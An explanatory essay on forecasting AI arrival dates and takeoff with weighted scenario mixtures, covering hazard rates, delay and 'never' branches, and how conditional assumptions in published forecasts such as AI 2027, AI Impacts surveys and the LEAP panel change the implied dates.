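# Scenario mixtures in forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

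## Arrival dates, branches and weights

A scenario mixture is a way of forecasting a date. The forecaster divides the future into mutually exclusive scenarios, gives each a probability, and estimates a probability distribution for the date in each. The forecast is the average of these distributions, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. In AI forecasting, the date is usually the first arrival of some defined level of capability, and people call forecasts of it "AI timelines". "Takeoff" is the period afterwards in which AI advances from that level to a much higher one. One scenario is normally a future in which AI companies carry on much as they do now. In the others, a war, a recession, a law or a technical dead end hinders them.

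Prominent forecasts often cover only the first of these. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, will arrive before 2028. TED-AI is a term used by the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the update, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated assumption is true. Calculating the overall chance of TED-AI before 2028 also requires estimates of how likely a slowdown is and how it would affect the arrival date.

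### An arrival date as a random quantity

T is the arrival date, measured in years from the day of the forecast. Nobody knows T, so the forecaster spreads probability over its possible values. One example is the forecast for TED-AI that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held in early 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay on planning when the date is deeply uncertain. Kokotajlo now expects TED-AI sooner, but the older numbers illustrate the terms well.

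The cumulative probability F(t) is the chance that the milestone has arrived by time t. Kokotajlo's F for 2028 was 0.27. F never decreases as t grows, and the survival function, 1 − F(t), is the chance that the milestone has not arrived by t.

The density f(t) is the slope of F at t, in probability per year. If the density is 0.20 per year, the probability of arrival in the next tenth of a year is about 2%. Over a longer period, the probability is the area under the density curve.

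The inverse of F takes a probability and gives a date, called a quantile. Statisticians also call this inverse the percent point function, as in *Related Distributions*, a page of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. Forecasters mostly quote p10, p50 (the median) and p90, the dates by which the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. Kokotajlo's were 2027, 2030 and some point after 2050.

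The mode is the date at which the density peaks. For Kokotajlo it was 2028, two years before his median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027, and many readers mistook the mode in the title for a central estimate. Seven months later the team explained in an added note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

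The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. If arrival in 2, 4 or 12 years is equally likely, the mean is 6 years and the median is 4. A few very late dates can make the mean much later, which is one reason to be careful about whether to report the mean or the median.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet, or f(t) / (1 − F(t)). Kokotajlo's forecast gives a coarse version by US presidential term. He put 28% on TED-AI arriving in the current term, 35% on the next and 13% on the one after. If the current term ends without TED-AI, 72% of the probability is left, and the chance for the next term is 35/72, or 49%. If that term also passes without it, the chance for the following one is 13/37, or about 35%. The hazard in this forecast therefore rises and then falls, so a forecaster still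 waiting in 2033 should give a lower chance of arrival in the next four years than one still waiting in 2029.

### Mixing distributions

Now split the future into branches, numbered 1 to n. Branch i has a weight wᵢ, its probability, and its own cumulative probability Fᵢ(t), which is the chance of arrival by t if that branch turns out to be the real one. The weights sum to one. The overall forecast is the mixture distribution:

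F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

The densities combine with the same weights. Because the branches are mutually exclusive, the probability that the milestone arrives by t is the sum, over all branches, of the probability that the branch occurs and the milestone arrives by t.

A computer simulation can produce the same mixture distribution by repeatedly picking a branch at random according to the weights, then drawing a date from that branch's distribution. After 100,000 repetitions, the share of runs with a date at or before t is close to F(t).

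The order of the steps matters because mixing distributions differs from averaging dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone arrives in exactly 2 years and a 50% chance that it arrives in exactly 20. The average is 11 years, but the forecast gives no probability to year 11, and a planner who prepares for that year will be either nine years late or nine years early. F jumps to 0.5 at year 2, stays flat until year 20 and then jumps to 1.

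The same mistake can occur in a simulation. If a programmer draws one date from each branch in every run and takes the weighted average of the draws, the result in the example is 11 every time. With realistic branches the error is harder to spot, because the output is a smooth, plausible hump, but the hump is far too narrow. The variance of a mixture (the average squared distance from the mean) is the average variance inside the branches plus the variance between the branches' means. In the example the first term is zero and the second is 81, so the standard deviation is 9 years. Averaging the dates removes the second term, which contains all the uncertainty about which branch will occur.

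The formula works whatever the components stand for, so a valid mixture can still mislead by leaving out a source of uncertainty. The August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is a weighted mixture of three methods for estimating when Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. AC is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. One method extrapolates the length of coding task that AIs can handle, another the speedup that AIs give to engineers, and the third the revenue of AI companies. All three are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so the mixture covers uncertainty about the method but not the chance of a war or a moratorium. Ord suggests in the Forethought essay that one could do a lot worse than a mixture of three experts' views, but that mixture has the same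 limit unless the experts themselves allowed for disruption.

### Delay, stagnation and never

In the baseline branch, AI development continues without a major interruption. The three kinds of disruption branch each enter the formula differently.

A fixed delay of d years shifts the baseline distribution later without changing its shape, so the branch's distribution is F₁(t − d). For example, an earthquake might shut the leading chip factories for three years, after which work resumes where it stopped. If the baseline gives a 40% chance of arrival by year 5, this branch gives 40% by year 8. If the length of the delay is uncertain, the forecaster averages F₁(t − d) over the possible values of d.

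A long-stagnation branch needs its own distribution of arrival dates. If investment collapses for a decade, or current methods reach their limits and researchers have to find new ones, the baseline curve fits poorly even when shifted to later dates. The forecaster has to choose a new centre and usually a wider spread in years. The branch's cumulative probability still eventually rises to 1.

In a "never" branch, the probability of arrival by time t is zero for all t. The branch adds nothing to the weighted sum, but its weight still counts toward the total of one, so the forecast's overall probability of arrival levels off at 1 minus that weight. In a simulation, a run that lands in this branch returns no date.

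Medical statisticians have used this last construction for decades and call it a cure model. Amico and Van Keilegom's review of the field explains that some subjects will never experience the event, and the analyst treats their event times as infinite. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, write the cumulative probability as pF(t), where p is the share of people who are susceptible. They trace the idea to a 1949 paper by Boag, who fitted such a model to records of 121 women with breast cancer. The cumulative probability of death in those records levels off below 1, and Maller and colleagues estimate from it that 30% of the patients were cured, with a 95% interval of 19% to 48%.

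The same mathematics applies to AI, but forecasters can't use the same method of estimation. Boag had 121 histories, many of them long enough to show the plateau. An AI forecaster has one unfinished history, from which nobody can yet tell "never" from "later than now", so the weight on "never" has to come from argument. Many forecasters therefore define "never" relative to a horizon, such as "not by 2100". This is sensible if they say so and don't count the same late arrivals twice, once in the tail of the stagnation branch and again under "never".

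### Arrival dates and takeoff lengths

Takeoff length is the time between two milestones, and it needs its own distribution. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts it separately from arrival dates. Eli Lifland's forecast there for the arrival of AC had a p10 of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a p90 of 2085. Lifland also gave a 30% chance that the step from AC to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. Both forecasts are all-things-considered, meaning that Lifland adjusted the model's output by judgment. The model alone gave 26% and 43% for the two takeoff probabilities.

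Within a single simulated future, the date of a later milestone is the date of the earlier one plus the takeoff length. This addition differs from mixing, which chooses between futures.

Evidence about one quantity may have little bearing on the other. The November update from Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, will likely arrive in 2027, and they also moved their forecast for TED-AI earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the TED-AI change because METR's finding concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for TED-AI mostly think the bottleneck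 comes later, for example in collecting data from fields outside AI, and METR's report has no evidence on that point. Tadepalli does not claim to know whether the bottleneck exists, but the objection is still sound. It applies to anyone who changes the forecast for a late milestone because of evidence about an early one without considering how the two are linked.

### The running example

The calculations in later sections use one invented forecast with three branches. It is not a prediction, and the milestone can be anything the reader likes.

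| Branch | Weight | Distribution of arrival date | Median | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | Lognormal | 4 years | 0.5 |
| Disruption (long stagnation) | 0.3 | Lognormal | 15 years | 0.4 |
| Never | 0.1 | None | – | – |

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its spread is symmetrical in ratios instead of years, so arrival in half the median time or less is as likely as arrival in twice the median time or more. The distribution gives no probability to dates before the forecast and has a long right tail, both of which suit waiting times. It also arises when many independent factors multiply.

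Sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm. It is easier to picture as a factor, e (about 2.718) raised to the power sigma. Roughly two-thirds of the probability lies between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it. The factor is 1.65 for the baseline, which gives a range of 2.4 to 6.6 years, and 1.49 for the disruption branch, which gives 10 to 22 years. The disruption branch has a wider range in years despite its smaller sigma because its median is larger.

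With Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet can compute, and ln for the natural logarithm, the forecast is:

F(t) = 0.6 × Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.5) + 0.3 × Φ(ln(t/15) / 0.4) + 0.1 × 0

At ten years the first Φ is 0.967 and the second is 0.155, so F(10) = 0.580 + 0.047 = 0.627.

| Years from forecast | Baseline F₁(t) | Disruption F₂(t) | Never F₃(t) | Mixture F(t) |
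|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.404 |
| 10 | 0.967 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.627 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.764 | 0 | 0.829 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.898 |

The last column rises quickly over the years when most baseline arrivals occur, then slows and levels off just under 0.9. By year 40, almost all the probability in the two branches that can produce an arrival has been counted, and nearly all of the remaining 0.102 belongs to the never branch. Because F stays below 0.9 at every finite date, this forecast has no p90. It also has no finite mean, because it gives a tenth of the probability to arrival never happening.

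The mixture does have a median, at about 6.4 years, well past the baseline's 4, even though the baseline is twice as likely as the next most likely branch. The hazard rate differs even more. Four years in, it is 0.40 per year for the baseline alone and 0.17 for the mixture, because by then more than half of the futures still without an arrival are in the other two branches.

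## Checking which disruptions a forecast leaves out

Forecasters often state their assumptions only once, in a caption, an appendix or the wording of a survey question, and people who quote the date leave them out. Readers can then easily mistake the baseline branch for the whole forecast. Anyone using a forecast should find the list of events it assumes will not happen, then check that the list applies to the particular number they want, though this check can be surprisingly hard.

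### AI 2027's timelines forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside *AI 2027*, estimates when a leading AI company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. It lists its assumptions at the top: no large-scale catastrophe such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant disruption to supply chains.

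Shortly afterwards they introduce a final "all-things-considered" forecast, which they say accounts for their two models and for other influences "such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". This is hard to reconcile with the list. The most obvious ways geopolitics could delay a superhuman coder are a major war, a cut in chip supply, and a law or treaty restricting AI development, and the list rules out most or all of these.

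The table gives the April 2025 medians, with 80% intervals in brackets. The time-horizon model extrapolates task length, as does one of the three methods in the August 2026 update. The benchmarks-and-gaps model estimates when AIs will reach top scores on a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for the skills those tasks don't test. The row for FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combines the views of three professional forecasters.

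| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | All-things-considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The assumptions may cover all three columns. The last column would then allow only for milder trouble, such as trade restrictions that fall short of a significant disruption, or a recession, which isn't on the list. It could also allow for events that speed things up, such as a race between governments. Alternatively, the assumptions may apply only to the models, and the last column may be a forecast for the world as it is. The technical details of the benchmarks-and-gaps model give some support to this second reading, because Lifland and Jurkovic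 repeat the assumptions about catastrophes and slowdowns there, though not the one about supply chains.

Jurkovic's numbers suggest that the no-disruption assumptions apply to the all-things-considered forecast as well as to the two models. Its interval ends in 2040, which leaves about a 10% chance that the milestone comes later or never. If the forecast had no conditions, that 10% would have to include every war, pandemic, law and chip shortage that could delay the milestone past 2040, as well as the chance that the technical problem is much harder than Jurkovic thinks. The two models, which assume no disruption, have intervals ending in 2033 and 2044. Since 2040 falls between those dates, the all-things-considered forecast doesn't seem to add much time for disruption. However, Jurkovic may have included disruptions and thought such long delays unlikely. The other two rows don't show which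 explanation is right, because "after 2050" is compatible with almost any allowance for disruption.

If the final column is conditional, a user who wants an overall forecast has to add a branch for disruptions. If the column already includes them, adding a branch counts the same wars and regulations twice. Unless the forecasters clarify which it is, the sensible course is to calculate the result both ways and see whether the difference affects the decision.

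Forecasters can also double count a disruption that a model already includes. The benchmarks-and-gaps model halves the growth rate of computing power from 2029, on the grounds that investment can't keep rising so fast, and makes a similar cut to the contribution of human researchers from about 2028. Its baseline therefore already includes an ordinary economic slowdown. Adding a branch for slower investment growth would count that slowdown twice, though a branch for a collapse in investment would be reasonable.

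The label "all-things-considered" doesn't reliably show which disruptions a forecast includes. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), Lifland moved the median for Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might hold AI back. Kokotajlo moved the model's dates back by a year and kept a 6% chance of no AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work) by 2050. The reasons Kokotajlo discussed were also mostly about technology. These corrections are sensible, but neither forecaster presented them as an estimate of the chance of war or regulation.

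### The AI Futures Project's clarification

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting when milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplementary materials had implied that they adjusted for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but they had given the question little thought, and some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to make their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible from then on, and they edited the supplementary materials to match.

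They explain briefly that they think a forecast of this kind is more informative than one that tries to account for how likely various levels of slowdown are. There is a good case for that view. Knowing a lot about AI research doesn't make someone good at predicting wars or treaties. Readers can adjust a conditional forecast for their own views on wars and treaties, but they can't remove an allowance of unknown size from a blended forecast. And for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, a forecast that already includes some chance that it will is partly circular.

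In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. They point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

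These are good reasons to publish a conditional forecast, but not to publish only one. The RAND recommendation calls for several scenarios, and the AI Futures Project's main forecast covers one. Someone planning a training programme or a power station needs to know when the technology will actually arrive. If the forecasters don't estimate the missing scenarios, that person has to, probably with less knowledge of how a chip shortage or a licensing law would affect AI research. The omitted disruptions could also affect the date more than anything the forecast includes. If regulation delays a milestone by 20 years, it will matter little whether the undisrupted median was 2028 or 2030.

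The chosen condition is also difficult to work with because "as fast as is technically feasible" could exclude far more than catastrophe and regulation. Companies wait for electricity connections, hold models back for testing and use computing power to serve customers when they could use it for research, and none of these delays is a technical limit. On a strict reading, the condition is almost certainly false, so the branch would have a weight close to zero and be useless in a mixture. The group presumably means something looser, since its own example is the absence of government intervention and it fits its model to trends that already include everyday delays. The user still has to guess which delays the condition allows.

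By November the condition had become "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is easier to put a probability on. But a war that destroys chip factories is not a deliberate slowdown of AI, so it is unclear whether the November forecast accounts for such a war.

Forecasts are also harder to compare over time when the conditions they assume change. The group's August medians for Automated Coder range from November 2027 to January 2030. If a forecaster's earlier dates included some allowance for slowdown, dropping it would make the new dates earlier even without new evidence about AI.

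### The AI Impacts surveys

In surveys, the condition is part of the question. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, gives the full text in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The survey defines high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the results by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, has the same wording. It derives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 from 1,714 answers.

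The condition is older than these surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used identical words in a questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They also quote a 2011 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom whose question began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Survey medians from well over a decade therefore describe a future without disruption.

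What counts as a disruption is less clear in the survey than in *AI 2027*. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic surely counts. A ban on training large AI models or a crash in AI investment might not, because nearly all of science would carry on. Respondents had to decide for themselves, so some of the 1,714 may have allowed for regulation while others ignored it. A user who adds a branch for regulation to the 2047 median risks counting some of its effect twice, though nobody can tell how much.

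People who cite the result can easily leave out the condition. Grace and colleagues say in their abstract that the 2047 figure holds "if science continues undisrupted", but the summary of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues gives 2047 as the survey's median without the condition.

The same survey asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That question didn't include the condition, and its median, from 774 answers, was 2116. The gap of 69 years is surprisingly large for two such similar milestones. In a preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention expected disruption to science as one conceivable cause, but the gap isn't necessarily a measure of how much disruption researchers expect.

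Disruption can't plausibly explain most of the gap. The HLMI forecast passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it is roughly 30% in 2037. The forecast for full automation is only 10% that year. For disruption alone to reduce 30% to 10%, it would have to prevent two-thirds of the cases in which full automation would otherwise arrive by 2037. Respondents would need to think a major breakdown in science within 14 years was more likely than not.

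Other differences between the questions probably matter more. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Phrasing alone can also move the dates a long way. All the HLMI respondents had the same instruction about disruption, but the half who gave years for fixed probabilities had a combined median of 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the half who gave probabilities for fixed years.

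### Putting the missing branch back

Once the condition is clear, the overall forecast is a mixture with two branches:

F(t) = p F_conditional(t) + (1 − p) F_disrupted(t)

Here p is the probability that the forecast's assumption holds, F_conditional is the published forecast and F_disrupted is the chance of arrival by time t if the assumption fails. The next section explains how to estimate p, but the estimate has to match the wording of the assumption. The assumptions in *AI 2027* exclude supply-chain disruption and deliberate slowdowns as well as catastrophes, so they should get a lower p than an assumption that excludes only catastrophes over the same period.

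F_disrupted can itself be a mixture. In the running example, p is 0.6, and the other 0.4 is split into 0.3 for long stagnation and 0.1 for "never". Within the disrupted futures, stagnation has a weight of 0.75 and "never" has a weight of 0.25. Stagnation gives a 0.155 chance of arrival by year 10, so F_disrupted(10) is 0.75 × 0.155, or 0.116. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.967 + 0.4 × 0.116 = 0.627, the same as the three-branch calculation.

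A user who can't estimate F_disrupted can still set limits on the overall probability. If disruptions only delay the milestone, F_disrupted lies between zero and F_conditional, so the overall probability lies between p × F_conditional and F_conditional. For example, if science has an 80% chance of avoiding major disruption, the survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 becomes an overall chance between 40% and 50%. The upper limit fails if some disruptions speed AI up, as a wartime research programme might.

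The lower limit also gives a quick estimate of the median. If the disrupted branch contributes no arrivals before the median, the overall forecast reaches 50% when p × F_conditional = 0.5, or F_conditional = 0.5/p. With p at 0.9, the overall median is the 55.6% point of the conditional distribution, and with p at 0.6 it is the 83.3% point. With p below 0.5, the overall forecast has no median unless the disrupted branch supplies some arrivals. In the running example, this method gives 6.5 years, close to the exact 6.4, because few arrivals in the stagnation branch come that early.

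Surveys that leave out "never" answers need a similar correction. Müller and Bostrom asked each expert for the year by which HLMI (defined as AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person) would be 90% likely. The median answer was 2075, but 28 of the 170 respondents, or 16.5%, ticked "never", and the averages exclude them. A "never" answer means that the expert's probability never reaches 90%, though the expert may still think HLMI is possible. Counting these answers as later than every date moves the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which can't be earlier than 2075 and is probably later. This correction accounts for doubts the experts had even assuming that science continues undisrupted, so a forecast would still need to add a disruption branch.

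### The LEAP panel's forecast for AGI

A 2026 survey provides nearly all the numbers needed for a full conversion. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the questions from April and May of that year. In one, respondents estimated the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this will happen if it does. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

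The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The other scenario is defined as this not happening before 2100, so F_disrupted is zero until then, and the overall probability by any earlier year is 80% of the conditional one.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
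| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the 62.5% point of the conditional distribution, since 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so linear interpolation, which assumes that the probability is spread evenly between the two dates, puts it at about 2057. A lognormal curve through the same points, starting in 2026, gives 2056, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

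The seven-year difference is easy to miss because the Forecasting Research Institute states the condition in its text but not in its heading, which gives a median forecast of AGI by 2050. A reader who sees only the heading would think the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50%, but the panel's answers imply about 40%. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their overall median must be later than that.

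Unlike the condition in *AI 2027*, this one doesn't exclude wars or regulation. LEAP forecasters give a date on the assumption that the event happens in time, so the median of 2050 can already include futures in which a war delays AGI from 2040 to 2060. The remaining 20% covers longer disruptions, but also technical failure, systems that cost too much, systems that companies never sell, and a panel that can't agree. Adding a separate war branch to the LEAP result would therefore be a mistake. For the same reason, LEAP's 2050 and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 are less comparable than they look, even apart from their different milestones.

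The figure of 2057 is also approximate because it combines the median of the experts' probabilities with a summary of their dates, and medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 20% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 85.5%, 16% and 25%, and the median of those is 25%.

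With real panels, the error can go in either direction, and its size depends on whether the people who doubt that AGI will come are also the ones who expect it late. Converting each person's answers into an overall distribution before combining the panel corrects the error, but this requires the individual responses. With only the published summaries, "the late 2050s" is a fairer description of the result than 2057.

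## Choosing the branches and their weights

The mixture formula needs branches that are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that every possible future falls into exactly one of them. A plain list of disasters doesn't meet this requirement. For example, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced AI chips, start a depression and lead governments to take over AI companies. A forecaster with separate branches for war, depression and regulation would count that future's probability three times.

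A branch for every combination of events would solve the problem, but five kinds of event have 32 combinations, and nobody can estimate the probabilities of most of them. It is easier to file each future under the event that first causes a major delay. The forecaster can also sort futures by effect, as the running example does with its "stagnation" and "never" branches. This is usually better for forecasting a date, because the date depends on how long the delay lasts and not on what caused it. The causes still matter for estimating how likely a delay is.

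"Major" needs a threshold, such as a delay of more than a year, with anything shorter staying in the baseline. The mixture also needs a small branch for disruptions nobody thought of, because otherwise their probability goes to the baseline. One way to test the definitions is to invent a few histories of the next 20 years and ask a colleague to assign each to a branch. If the colleague hesitates, the definitions need work. It doesn't matter if two branches can produce the same date, since a slow baseline and a short war might both lead to arrival in 2035.

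### An AGI forecast with explicit disruption odds

Published AGI forecasts rarely put numbers on disruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did so in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. They list ten conditions that must all be met by 2043, estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones are met, and multiply the probabilities. Five conditions are technical, and the other five concern avoiding "derailment", a delay that pushes transformative AGI past 2043.

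| Cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it | How they reach the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | Guess |
| Delay caused by AIs themselves | 90% | Guess |
| War | 70% | 40% chance of severe war, 75% chance that it delays AGI enough |
| Pandemic | 90% | 5% chance of derailment by a natural one, 5% by an engineered one |
| Depression | 95% | 0.5% a year for 20 years, half of them delaying AGI enough |

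Multiplying the five gives a 38% chance of avoiding all of them. War, pandemic and depression alone leave a 60% chance.

The depression estimate is the simplest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count only the Great Depression as having clearly slowed technology in about 200 years of US history. Patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not regain their peak until the 1960s. One such depression in 200 years gives a rate of 0.5% a year, or roughly 10% over 20 years, and they assume half of depressions would cause enough delay. But one event is very little evidence, and the standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8% a year. The chance of a depression within 20 years could therefore be anywhere from under 1% to 43%.

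For natural pandemics, they start from a published estimate of about a 1% chance per year of one as deadly as the 1918 flu, or 18% over 20 years. They reduce this to a 5% chance of derailment, partly because AI should help develop countermeasures. For severe engineered pandemics, the forecasts they found imply roughly 2–6% over the same period, and they settle on 5%.

The war estimate draws on many more forecasts, but the final figure is still a judgment. In 2021 a group of superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years, or 36% over 15 years if the risk stays constant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also use polls in which about 8% of international relations experts predicted that China would use force within a year. They tentatively treat this as an 8% yearly risk, which gives 71% over 15 years. This step is weak because the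 share of experts who predict a war is not the probability of a war. If every expert thought the chance was 20%, none would predict one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves lean lower, toward around 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but they raise the overall figure to 40% because a country that sees a rival about to build AGI has a reason to attack.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" has no event frequencies for regulation or for delay caused by AIs, so its probabilities of avoiding them are guesses. It cites technologies that societies have held back, such as nuclear power and human cloning, and suggests that early AGIs might themselves advise people to slow down. The two probabilities multiply to 63%, which lowers the forecast almost as much as war, pandemic and depression do together.

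A forecaster can turn the five estimates into mutually exclusive branches by assigning each future to the first item in the table that derails it. Regulation gets 30%, AI-caused delay gets 10% of the remaining 70%, and so on. These weights assume that all the technical steps succeed.

| Branch | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 0.30 | 30.0% |
| AI-caused delay | 0.70 × 0.10 | 7.0% |
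| War | 0.63 × 0.30 | 18.9% |
| Pandemic | 0.441 × 0.10 | 4.4% |
| Depression | 0.397 × 0.05 | 2.0% |
| None of these | 0.397 × 0.95 | 37.7% |

War has a weight of 18.9% instead of 30% because the regulation and AI-caused branches already contain some of the futures with wars. If war were the first branch and the same estimates held, war would get 30% and regulation would fall to 21%, but "none of these" would stay at 37.7%.

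These are weights for derailment past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40%, but they expect a quarter of those futures to reach transformative AGI by the deadline anyway, which leaves 30%. A mixture that gives its war branch a separate distribution of arrival dates should start from 40%, because that distribution will already account for the wars that cause little delay. Starting from 30% would discount for those wars twice.

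### Whether multiplying forces a low answer

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the objection that any long list of uncertain steps will produce a tiny number (even ten steps at 80% each come to only 11%), and they describe two ways such a calculation can go wrong. It can leave out alternative routes to the same outcome, or it can use probabilities that ignore the success of the earlier steps. Their example of the second error is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages at 50% each. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance of surviving the sixth is above 50%.

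They reply that their steps are general enough to cover any route and that their probabilities depend on the earlier steps. They assume, for example, that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's world and faces a higher risk of war. They also apply the method to 2100 and get 41%, with a 72% chance of avoiding all five disruptions. The chance of avoiding derailment rises with the later deadline because AI development has time to recover from a war or a depression.

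The 2100 result shows that the method can give a high answer, but it doesn't show that the 2043 probabilities are properly conditional. The depression rate, for instance, comes straight from the historical record, but a world that has already avoided a major war and a severe pandemic should have a lower risk of depression than that record suggests. If all five disruption estimates were unconditional, the chance of avoiding all five disruptions could be as low as 15%, if no two occurred in the same future, or as high as 70%, if they overlapped as much as possible. That range is wide enough to justify directly estimating the chance that nothing on the list causes a major delay, then comparing it with the product of the five estimates.

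Disruptions contribute little to the final forecast. The five technical estimates are 60% for inventing the algorithms, 40% for finding a way for AGIs to learn faster than people do, 16% for getting the running cost below $25 an hour, 60% for cheap and capable robots, and 46% for making enough chips and electricity. Multiplied together, they give 1.1%, so the forecast would be about 1% even with no wars, pandemics, depressions or regulation. Someone can reject the technical estimates and still find the disruption estimates useful.

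The two software estimates now look too low. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their doubts about algorithms by citing the slow progress of self-driving cars and walking robots, and a decade of failure to simulate a worm with 302 neurons. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) described AI systems as already surpassing experts in certain domains. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take human experts about three hours. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought AI was unlikely to speed up its own development much before transformative AGI arrived. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is evidence against that. Progress in software is weaker evidence about the other three estimates, because an AI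 that is excellent at programming could still be too expensive for most work, or lack the robots and chips to do it.

### From a yearly hazard to a weight

The disruption estimates cover about 20 years, so they are too high for a milestone that might arrive in four. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably arrive near the end of that period, and they suggest that readers who expect it within five or ten years may want to use a substantially lower probability of derailment.

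A hazard rate makes the adjustment straightforward. Suppose a disruption has a constant hazard of 3% a year. The chance of getting through a tenth of a year without it is about 99.7%, and the chance of getting through four years is 0.997 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 0.887. With ever smaller steps, this product approaches exp(−rate × years), so the chance that the disruption happens is:

weight = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

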